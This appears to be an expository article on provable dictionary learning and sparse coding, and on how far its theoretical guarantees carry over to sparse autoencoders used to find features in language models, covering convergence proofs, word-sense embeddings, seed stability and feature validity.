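The 2015 paper's title calls its algorithms "neural" because a simple network of neurons could carry out Algorithm 2 using only local information. Appendix E sketches one with three layers. The bottom layer receives the sample y and passes it to the middle layer. The top layer computes the code z, and the middle layer then computes the residual y − Bz. The connections between the middle and top layers store the dictionary. Each connection changes in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends, which neuroscientists call a Hebbian rule, although Algorithm 2 uses only the sign of the top neuron's activity. Arora and colleagues also sketch how neurons might find the starting guess, but they know of no two-layer network that does it. The sketch shows that a brain could run such an algorithm, but it isn't evidence that one does.

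The same computation is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input through a hidden layer. The encoder multiplies the input by a matrix, adds a bias to each hidden unit and applies a nonlinear function. The decoder multiplies the result by another matrix. With encoder matrix Bᵀ, decoder matrix B, zero biases and the threshold as the nonlinear function, the hidden layer is z = threshold(Bᵀy) and the output is Bz. So the step called decoding in sparse coding is the encoder of an autoencoder with shared weights.

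Training an autoencoder differs slightly from applying Olshausen and Field's rule, which moves atom i along zᵢ(y − Bz). Ordinary gradient descent on the autoencoder's reconstruction error adds the term ⟨Bᵢ, y − Bz⟩y, because changing Bᵢ also changes the code.

Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017), in *Sparse coding and autoencoders*, studied this gradient for non-negative codes and the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. They proved that a suitable bias lets the hidden layer recover the right support when the weights are near the true dictionary. They also proved that the average gradient becomes negligible, as m grows, everywhere in a small neighbourhood of the true dictionary. This doesn't show that training would end up at the true dictionary, because a nearly flat region may not contain a minimum. Their experiments do suggest a local minimum nearby.

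Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2019) proved in *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* that if the weights start within about 1/log n of the true dictionary, the error shrinks geometrically. For codes with random signs, it falls to about k/n per atom. The proof assumes unlimited samples, replaces the exact gradient with a close approximation, and rescales the atoms to length one after every step.

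The ReLU result of Nguyen and colleagues also requires the bias to shrink towards zero during training. A negative bias removes interference from other atoms but also makes the active coefficients too small, and they found no fixed value that removed the interference while keeping the coefficients large enough. The result covers only about log² n active atoms.

They tried other starting points in a small experiment with ten atoms in 784 dimensions and one atom per sample. Training reached a low reconstruction error when it started from a perturbed copy of the true dictionary, from principal components or, when there was little noise, from random weights. But only the perturbed copy led to the true atoms, so even in this easy case a low reconstruction error did not mean the network had found the right dictionary.

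### Denser codes and random starts since 2015

The 2015 paper leaves open how to handle more than √n active atoms and why random starts work. Researchers have since made much more progress on the first question.

Ruetz and Schnass (2023), in *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning*, proved convergence for two popular methods, the method of optimal directions and a close relative of K-SVD. For well-spread dictionaries, both converge when started within about 1/log m of the true dictionary, even when k is as large as n/log m. Ignoring constants, this would allow about 4,300 active atoms in the example. The theorem also holds when some atoms are much more common than others.

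That still leaves the problem of finding an initial guess. *More Algorithms for Provable Dictionary Learning*, the 2014 follow-up to the clustering work, handled denser codes for a special class of dictionaries, but took more than polynomial time. Novikov and White (2022), in *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm that needs no initial guess. Like the pairwise method, it computes a weighted covariance matrix, but it weights the samples by their inner products with one chosen sample. The k leading eigenvectors then approximately span the atoms in that sample, and intersecting the subspaces found from different samples isolates single atoms.

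The algorithm of Novikov and White works for k up to n divided by slightly more than log⁶ n, and can reach any accuracy with enough samples. The dictionary must behave much like a random one, and the densest codes may require about n⁴ samples. This result too concerns extremely large n, since log⁶ n is about 1.6 million when n is 50,000.

Random starts are better understood for complete dictionaries, where m = n. *Simple Alternating Minimization Provably Solves Complete Dictionary Learning* (2022) cites a proof by Sun and colleagues that a smoothed version of the complete problem has no false local minima. For overcomplete dictionaries, Chatterji and Bartlett claimed to prove in *Alternating minimization for dictionary learning* (2017) that alternating minimization converges from a random start. They later found that the claim was wrong, and their corrected theorem assumes a start near the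 true dictionary.

Ruetz and Schnass state that no standard alternating method has been proved to recover an overcomplete dictionary without such a start. Their theorem allows starting atoms that are almost perpendicular to the true ones, as long as each starting atom clearly matches one true atom better than any other. A random start is unlikely to satisfy this for every atom, and they note that some well-behaved starts lead to the wrong dictionary. They expect most atoms to converge from a random start, but have not proved it. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still describes alternating minimization as converging to the correct solution "at least locally".

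## How far do the guarantees carry over to dictionaries learned from neural networks?

The 2014 and 2015 theorems apply to data generated by a true dictionary. People who look for features inside neural networks don't know whether such a dictionary exists, and the best-known studies use neither algorithm. These studies do use the same model, y = Ax, and some cite the theorems. A later paper by Arora and other co-authors, on the meanings of words, provides a more direct link.

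### Sparse coding of word embeddings

A word embedding represents each word as a vector, learned from the words that tend to appear nearby. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) argued that the vector for a word with several meanings, such as "tie", is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors those meanings would have as separate words, with weights proportional to how often each meaning occurs.

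To test this, they invented ambiguous words by picking random pairs of words and replacing both words in each pair with a single new token throughout Wikipedia. They then learned a vector for each token. With ten pairs, the learned vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the predicted sums. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the similarity was still above 0.7.

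Knowing that a vector is a sum isn't enough to recover its terms, so Arora and colleagues required all the words to share a limited set of directions. This is dictionary learning with word vectors as the samples. They used 300-dimensional embeddings, about 2,000 atoms and at most five atoms per word. Most atoms look like topics. For example, one has "orchestra", "philharmonic" and "conductor" among its nearest words. The five atoms for "tie" correspond to clothing, sports leagues, match scores, electrical wiring and, apparently by mistake, opera singers.

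They found the atoms with standard K-SVD, and the theorems would not have covered this problem anyway. With five atoms per word, the incoherence guarantee for sparse recovery requires inner products between atoms below about 0.1, but they regard two topics as quite different once their inner product is below 0.5. Their vocabulary provided fewer than 70,000 words as samples, while the 2014 grouping would need about m²/k², or 160,000, even ignoring the logarithmic factor.

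They had evidence of stability rather than a proof. When they ran K-SVD from different random starts, a large fraction of the atoms from one run had a close match in another.

### Why Anthropic chose a "weak" method

In *Towards monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic credits the work on word senses and applies the same sparse coding model to a small language model. The motivation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. One neuron in the language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

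The method was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an autoencoder trained to reconstruct its input from a few active hidden units. For a vector y of neuron activations, it computes

z = ReLU(E(y − b) + c) and ŷ = Bz + b,

and training minimizes

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

over 8 billion samples. The columns of B are the atoms, and λ sets how heavily training penalizes active units. Unlike the 2015 algorithm, an SAE of this kind doesn't have to use Bᵀ as its encoder. Anthropic found that where atoms were similar, the matching encoder directions tilted further apart, which reduced interference between them.

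Anthropic tried several standard dictionary learning methods and ran into problems with overfitting. It prefers sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because they scale easily to very large datasets and because the classic methods might be "too strong". A method that solves a hard optimization problem for every sample could extract features that the network itself cannot access. The network's layers mostly take weighted sums and apply a simple nonlinear function, and an SAE's encoder can do little more than that.

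The thresholding step of the 2015 algorithm is weak in the same sense, but the theorem shows that a weak encoder is enough when codes are very sparse and the dictionary is nearly right. With denser codes, the choice of encoder matters more. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, generated data from 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, with 40 active per sample, more than √768 (about 28). They trained SAEs from different random seeds and compared which atoms were active. For SAEs that allow negative coefficients, the atoms active in both runs made up 49% of those active in either. This rose to 91% when orthogonal matching pursuit computed the codes from the same learned dictionaries, which suggests that the dictionaries were good but the SAE encoder couldn't make full use of them.

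That may not be a fault if the goal is to find what the network can extract. But it means an SAE can give an inaccurate code even when its dictionary is nearly right.

### Where the assumptions differ

| Assumption in the 2014 and 2015 theorems | Typical situation with SAEs |
|---|---|
| Nonzero coefficients average to zero | Codes are never negative |
| All atoms are about equally common | Some features are 1,000 times as common as others |
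| Atoms occur together about as often as by chance | Some features occur only alongside a broader one |
| Any two atoms are nearly perpendicular | Related features often have similar directions |
| Known sparsity and, in 2015, a start near the true dictionary | Tuned sparsity and a random start |

(The 2014 paper's Theorem 1.6 relaxes some of these assumptions, at the cost of a much looser error bound.)

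Non-negative codes are most harmful when features are hierarchical. Suppose a learner averages the samples that contain the feature "dog", and every one also contains "pet". The "pet" terms would cancel out and leave the direction for "dog" if their coefficients were negative as often as positive, but because they are always positive, the average is "dog" plus "pet". Subtracting the mean of the whole dataset doesn't fix this, because "pet" is much more common in samples that contain "dog" than in other samples.

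The training objective can also favour such mixtures. Peng and colleagues consider a dictionary with only two atoms to represent "pet", "dog" and "cat". The best such dictionary has one atom for "pet" plus "dog" and one for "pet" plus "cat", so no atom is active for all pets, which is called feature splitting. With a third atom, and enough active atoms per sample, the dictionary can represent all three features separately. They saw this pattern in real SAEs, where a feature for the prefix "a" was clear in small SAEs, weaker in medium-sized ones and clear again in the largest. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs more active atoms.

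A larger dictionary may not help if training penalizes the sum of the coefficients, as Anthropic's did. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, proves that in an optimal dictionary under this penalty, no feature is active only when another is active. For example, if "pet" and "dog" are perpendicular and both have coefficient 1, separate atoms incur a penalty of 2, while a single atom halfway between them needs a coefficient of only √2 (about 1.41). Peng and colleagues instead limit the number of active atoms, which doesn't penalize large coefficients. Dorrell concludes that feature splitting is not good evidence that networks lack hierarchies.

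Unequal frequencies are a problem for the 2014 algorithm because it uses a single cutoff for all atoms. Anthropic reports that its features were typically active on between one in a thousand and one in a million tokens (words or pieces of words). In the large example, an atom that occurs in one in a million samples would be in only 100 of the 10⁸ samples, too few for the triple test, which requires 1,000 common neighbours.

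Peng and colleagues prove a result that allows for unequal frequencies. If a dictionary has room for only some of the true atoms, but its reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible, it contains a close match for every atom that is common enough relative to the combined frequency of all the atoms it has no room for. This guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the theorem guarantees close matches for only about 64 true atoms in a dictionary of 4,096, ignoring constants. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more. The theorem also doesn't show that training will find a dictionary with such a low error.

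It isn't clear how much of the similarity between atoms comes from the network itself. Anthropic found clusters of related features, such as three for text in an encoding called base64, and suggested that these features are also close together in the network. Peng and colleagues suggest that many such atoms are mixtures that share a parent. They compared features for prefixes beginning with "a" and found a median cosine of 0.144 in an SAE with about 32,000 atoms, but only 0.008 in one with 131,000. Nelson and colleagues note that non-negative codes can also produce pairs of nearly opposite atoms, because each atom can contribute in only one direction. The inner product of such a pair is close to −1, so it violates incoherence almost as much as a pair can.

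Random starts can fail even in tiny problems. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) describes an SAE with two features and two hidden units, in which only the more strongly activated unit fires. If the first unit responds more strongly to both features, the second never fires and gets no training signal. The first unit's atom settles on a weighted average of the two features, and gradient descent can't escape.

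Anthropic's SAEs also had dead units, which Anthropic periodically reset towards samples that the SAE reconstructed badly. This method uses the data to choose new atoms, as the 2015 initialization does, but it has no comparable guarantee.

### A proof that starts from random weights

Chen and colleagues designed a theory for conditions closer to those of SAEs. They assume that codes are non-negative and that the number of active atoms, k, stays constant as the dictionary grows. Atoms can occur together more often than by chance, but of the samples that contain one atom, the fraction that also contain any given other atom must be well below 1/√m. In the large example, 1/√m is about 0.003, or some 30 times the chance rate. The theorem excludes strict hierarchies, because every sample that contains a child feature also contains its parent, which makes the fraction 1. In simulations with 256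 features, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached the 1/√m limit.

The proof assumes that the true atoms are random directions. The algorithm starts with many hidden units, each with a random weight vector, and a sample activates a unit only if its inner product with that unit's weight vector is large. At every step, the algorithm moves each weight vector towards the average of the samples that activate its unit, then rescales it. If a vector starts unusually close to one atom, most of those samples have a large coefficient on that atom, so the step moves the vector closer to it. With enough units, every atom has one that starts close enough. Theorem 6.1 shows that after a constant number of steps, each atom has a unit whose weight vector points almost exactly along it.

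The catch is the number of units. If a unit fires on a fraction p of the samples, and the k active atoms in each sample have equal coefficients, the proof needs roughly

m × (1/p)ᵏ

units. For 384 atoms, with k = 3 and p = 0.01, that is about 400 million. In the large example, where k = 10 and p must be below about 1/√m, it would be at least 10³⁰. The requirement is much milder for atoms that sometimes dominate a sample.

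In simulations, Chen and colleagues needed no more than about three units per atom. They attribute the gap between this number and the one in their proof to a simplification that makes the SAE's output too small for the units to affect one another. In ordinary training, once one unit has learned an atom, the reconstruction accounts for it, so other units are less likely to learn it again.

Chen and colleagues describe their theorem as the first proof that an SAE training algorithm recovers all the features, but a 2019 proof by Nguyen and colleagues already covered autoencoder training that starts near the true dictionary. The newer theorem appears to be the first to cover a random start, though only for a simplified form of training.

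They also tested a fuller version of the method, which adjusts each unit's bias to control how often it fires, on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Nobody knows the true features of these models, so they measured reconstruction, sparsity and consistency between random seeds. The method was more consistent than a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest hidden values. But an SAE trained with the usual penalty on the sum of the coefficients was even more consistent in three of four comparisons. These comparisons covered only the most strongly or most selectively active units, about 200 or 33 out of 66,000.

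### Do different runs find the same dictionary?

When the true dictionary is unknown, checking whether separate runs agree is a natural substitute for testing recovery. Two runs that disagree can't both have found the true dictionary. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs learn different features when only the random seed changes.

Two runs can learn fairly similar dictionaries and still produce different codes for the same input. Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on a small language model, Pythia-160M, with 40 active atoms per input. Matched atoms from two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but the runs shared only about 23 of their 40 active atoms on a given input. Allowing negative coefficients increased the agreement and slightly raised the reconstruction error. A more powerful encoder then lowered both the error and the agreement. Better reconstruction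 is therefore not a sign that an SAE is closer to a unique answer.

Peng and colleagues report more encouraging results. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 atoms on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In the SAEs with 4,096 atoms, 72.6% of the atoms for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in every larger SAE. They also trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on different collections of text, and between 26% and 59% of the atoms matched across collections. For principal component analysis, the match rate across collections was at most 15%, with a median of 1%.

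These results are compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose, since common features may reappear in every run while rare ones vary. Peng and colleagues found that more common features were more likely to persist. The roughly 3,000 persistent atoms from a 4,096-atom SAE are only about 2% of the largest dictionary, so most of its atoms could still be unstable. The tests also didn't cover a language model's activations on individual tokens, where much SAE research is done.

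Matching is also a much looser standard than recovery in the theorems. Peng and colleagues count two atoms as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows a distance of up to 0.77 between them. By comparison, the 2015 theorem's error in the large example is on the order of 0.014.

### Features of the network or of the text?

Even perfect agreement would not show that the features belong to the network. Text has its own regularities, and an SAE might find the same ones every time because they affect the activations of almost any network. Anthropic tested this with a transformer (the usual type of language model) whose weights it had randomized. The SAE still found many features that an automated test could explain, and their median score was higher than that of the trained model's features. Many of them fired on a single token, and when Anthropic set those aside, the trained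 model's features scored higher.

The effects of features on the model's output are better evidence, because the SAE's training doesn't use that output. One of Anthropic's features responds to Arabic script. Removing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and fixing it at a high value changed what the model wrote. In a broader test, Anthropic gave its model Claude a description of each feature and asked which tokens the feature would make more likely. The median accuracy was 74% for features from the trained model and 50%, the same as guessing, for features from the randomized one.

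These tests show that the directions affect the network's output, but not that they are its basic units, since a mixture of "pet" and "dog" would also affect the output in sensible ways. Dorrell found that real SAEs satisfy the conditions for an optimal dictionary on their training data but increasingly fail them on less similar data, which is a further sign that SAE features depend on the data.

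Some networks also have neurons that are fairly easy to interpret, so Anthropic checked that the features it studied closely were not just neurons. For example, of the 20 inputs that most activated each neuron, only one input for one neuron contained Arabic script.
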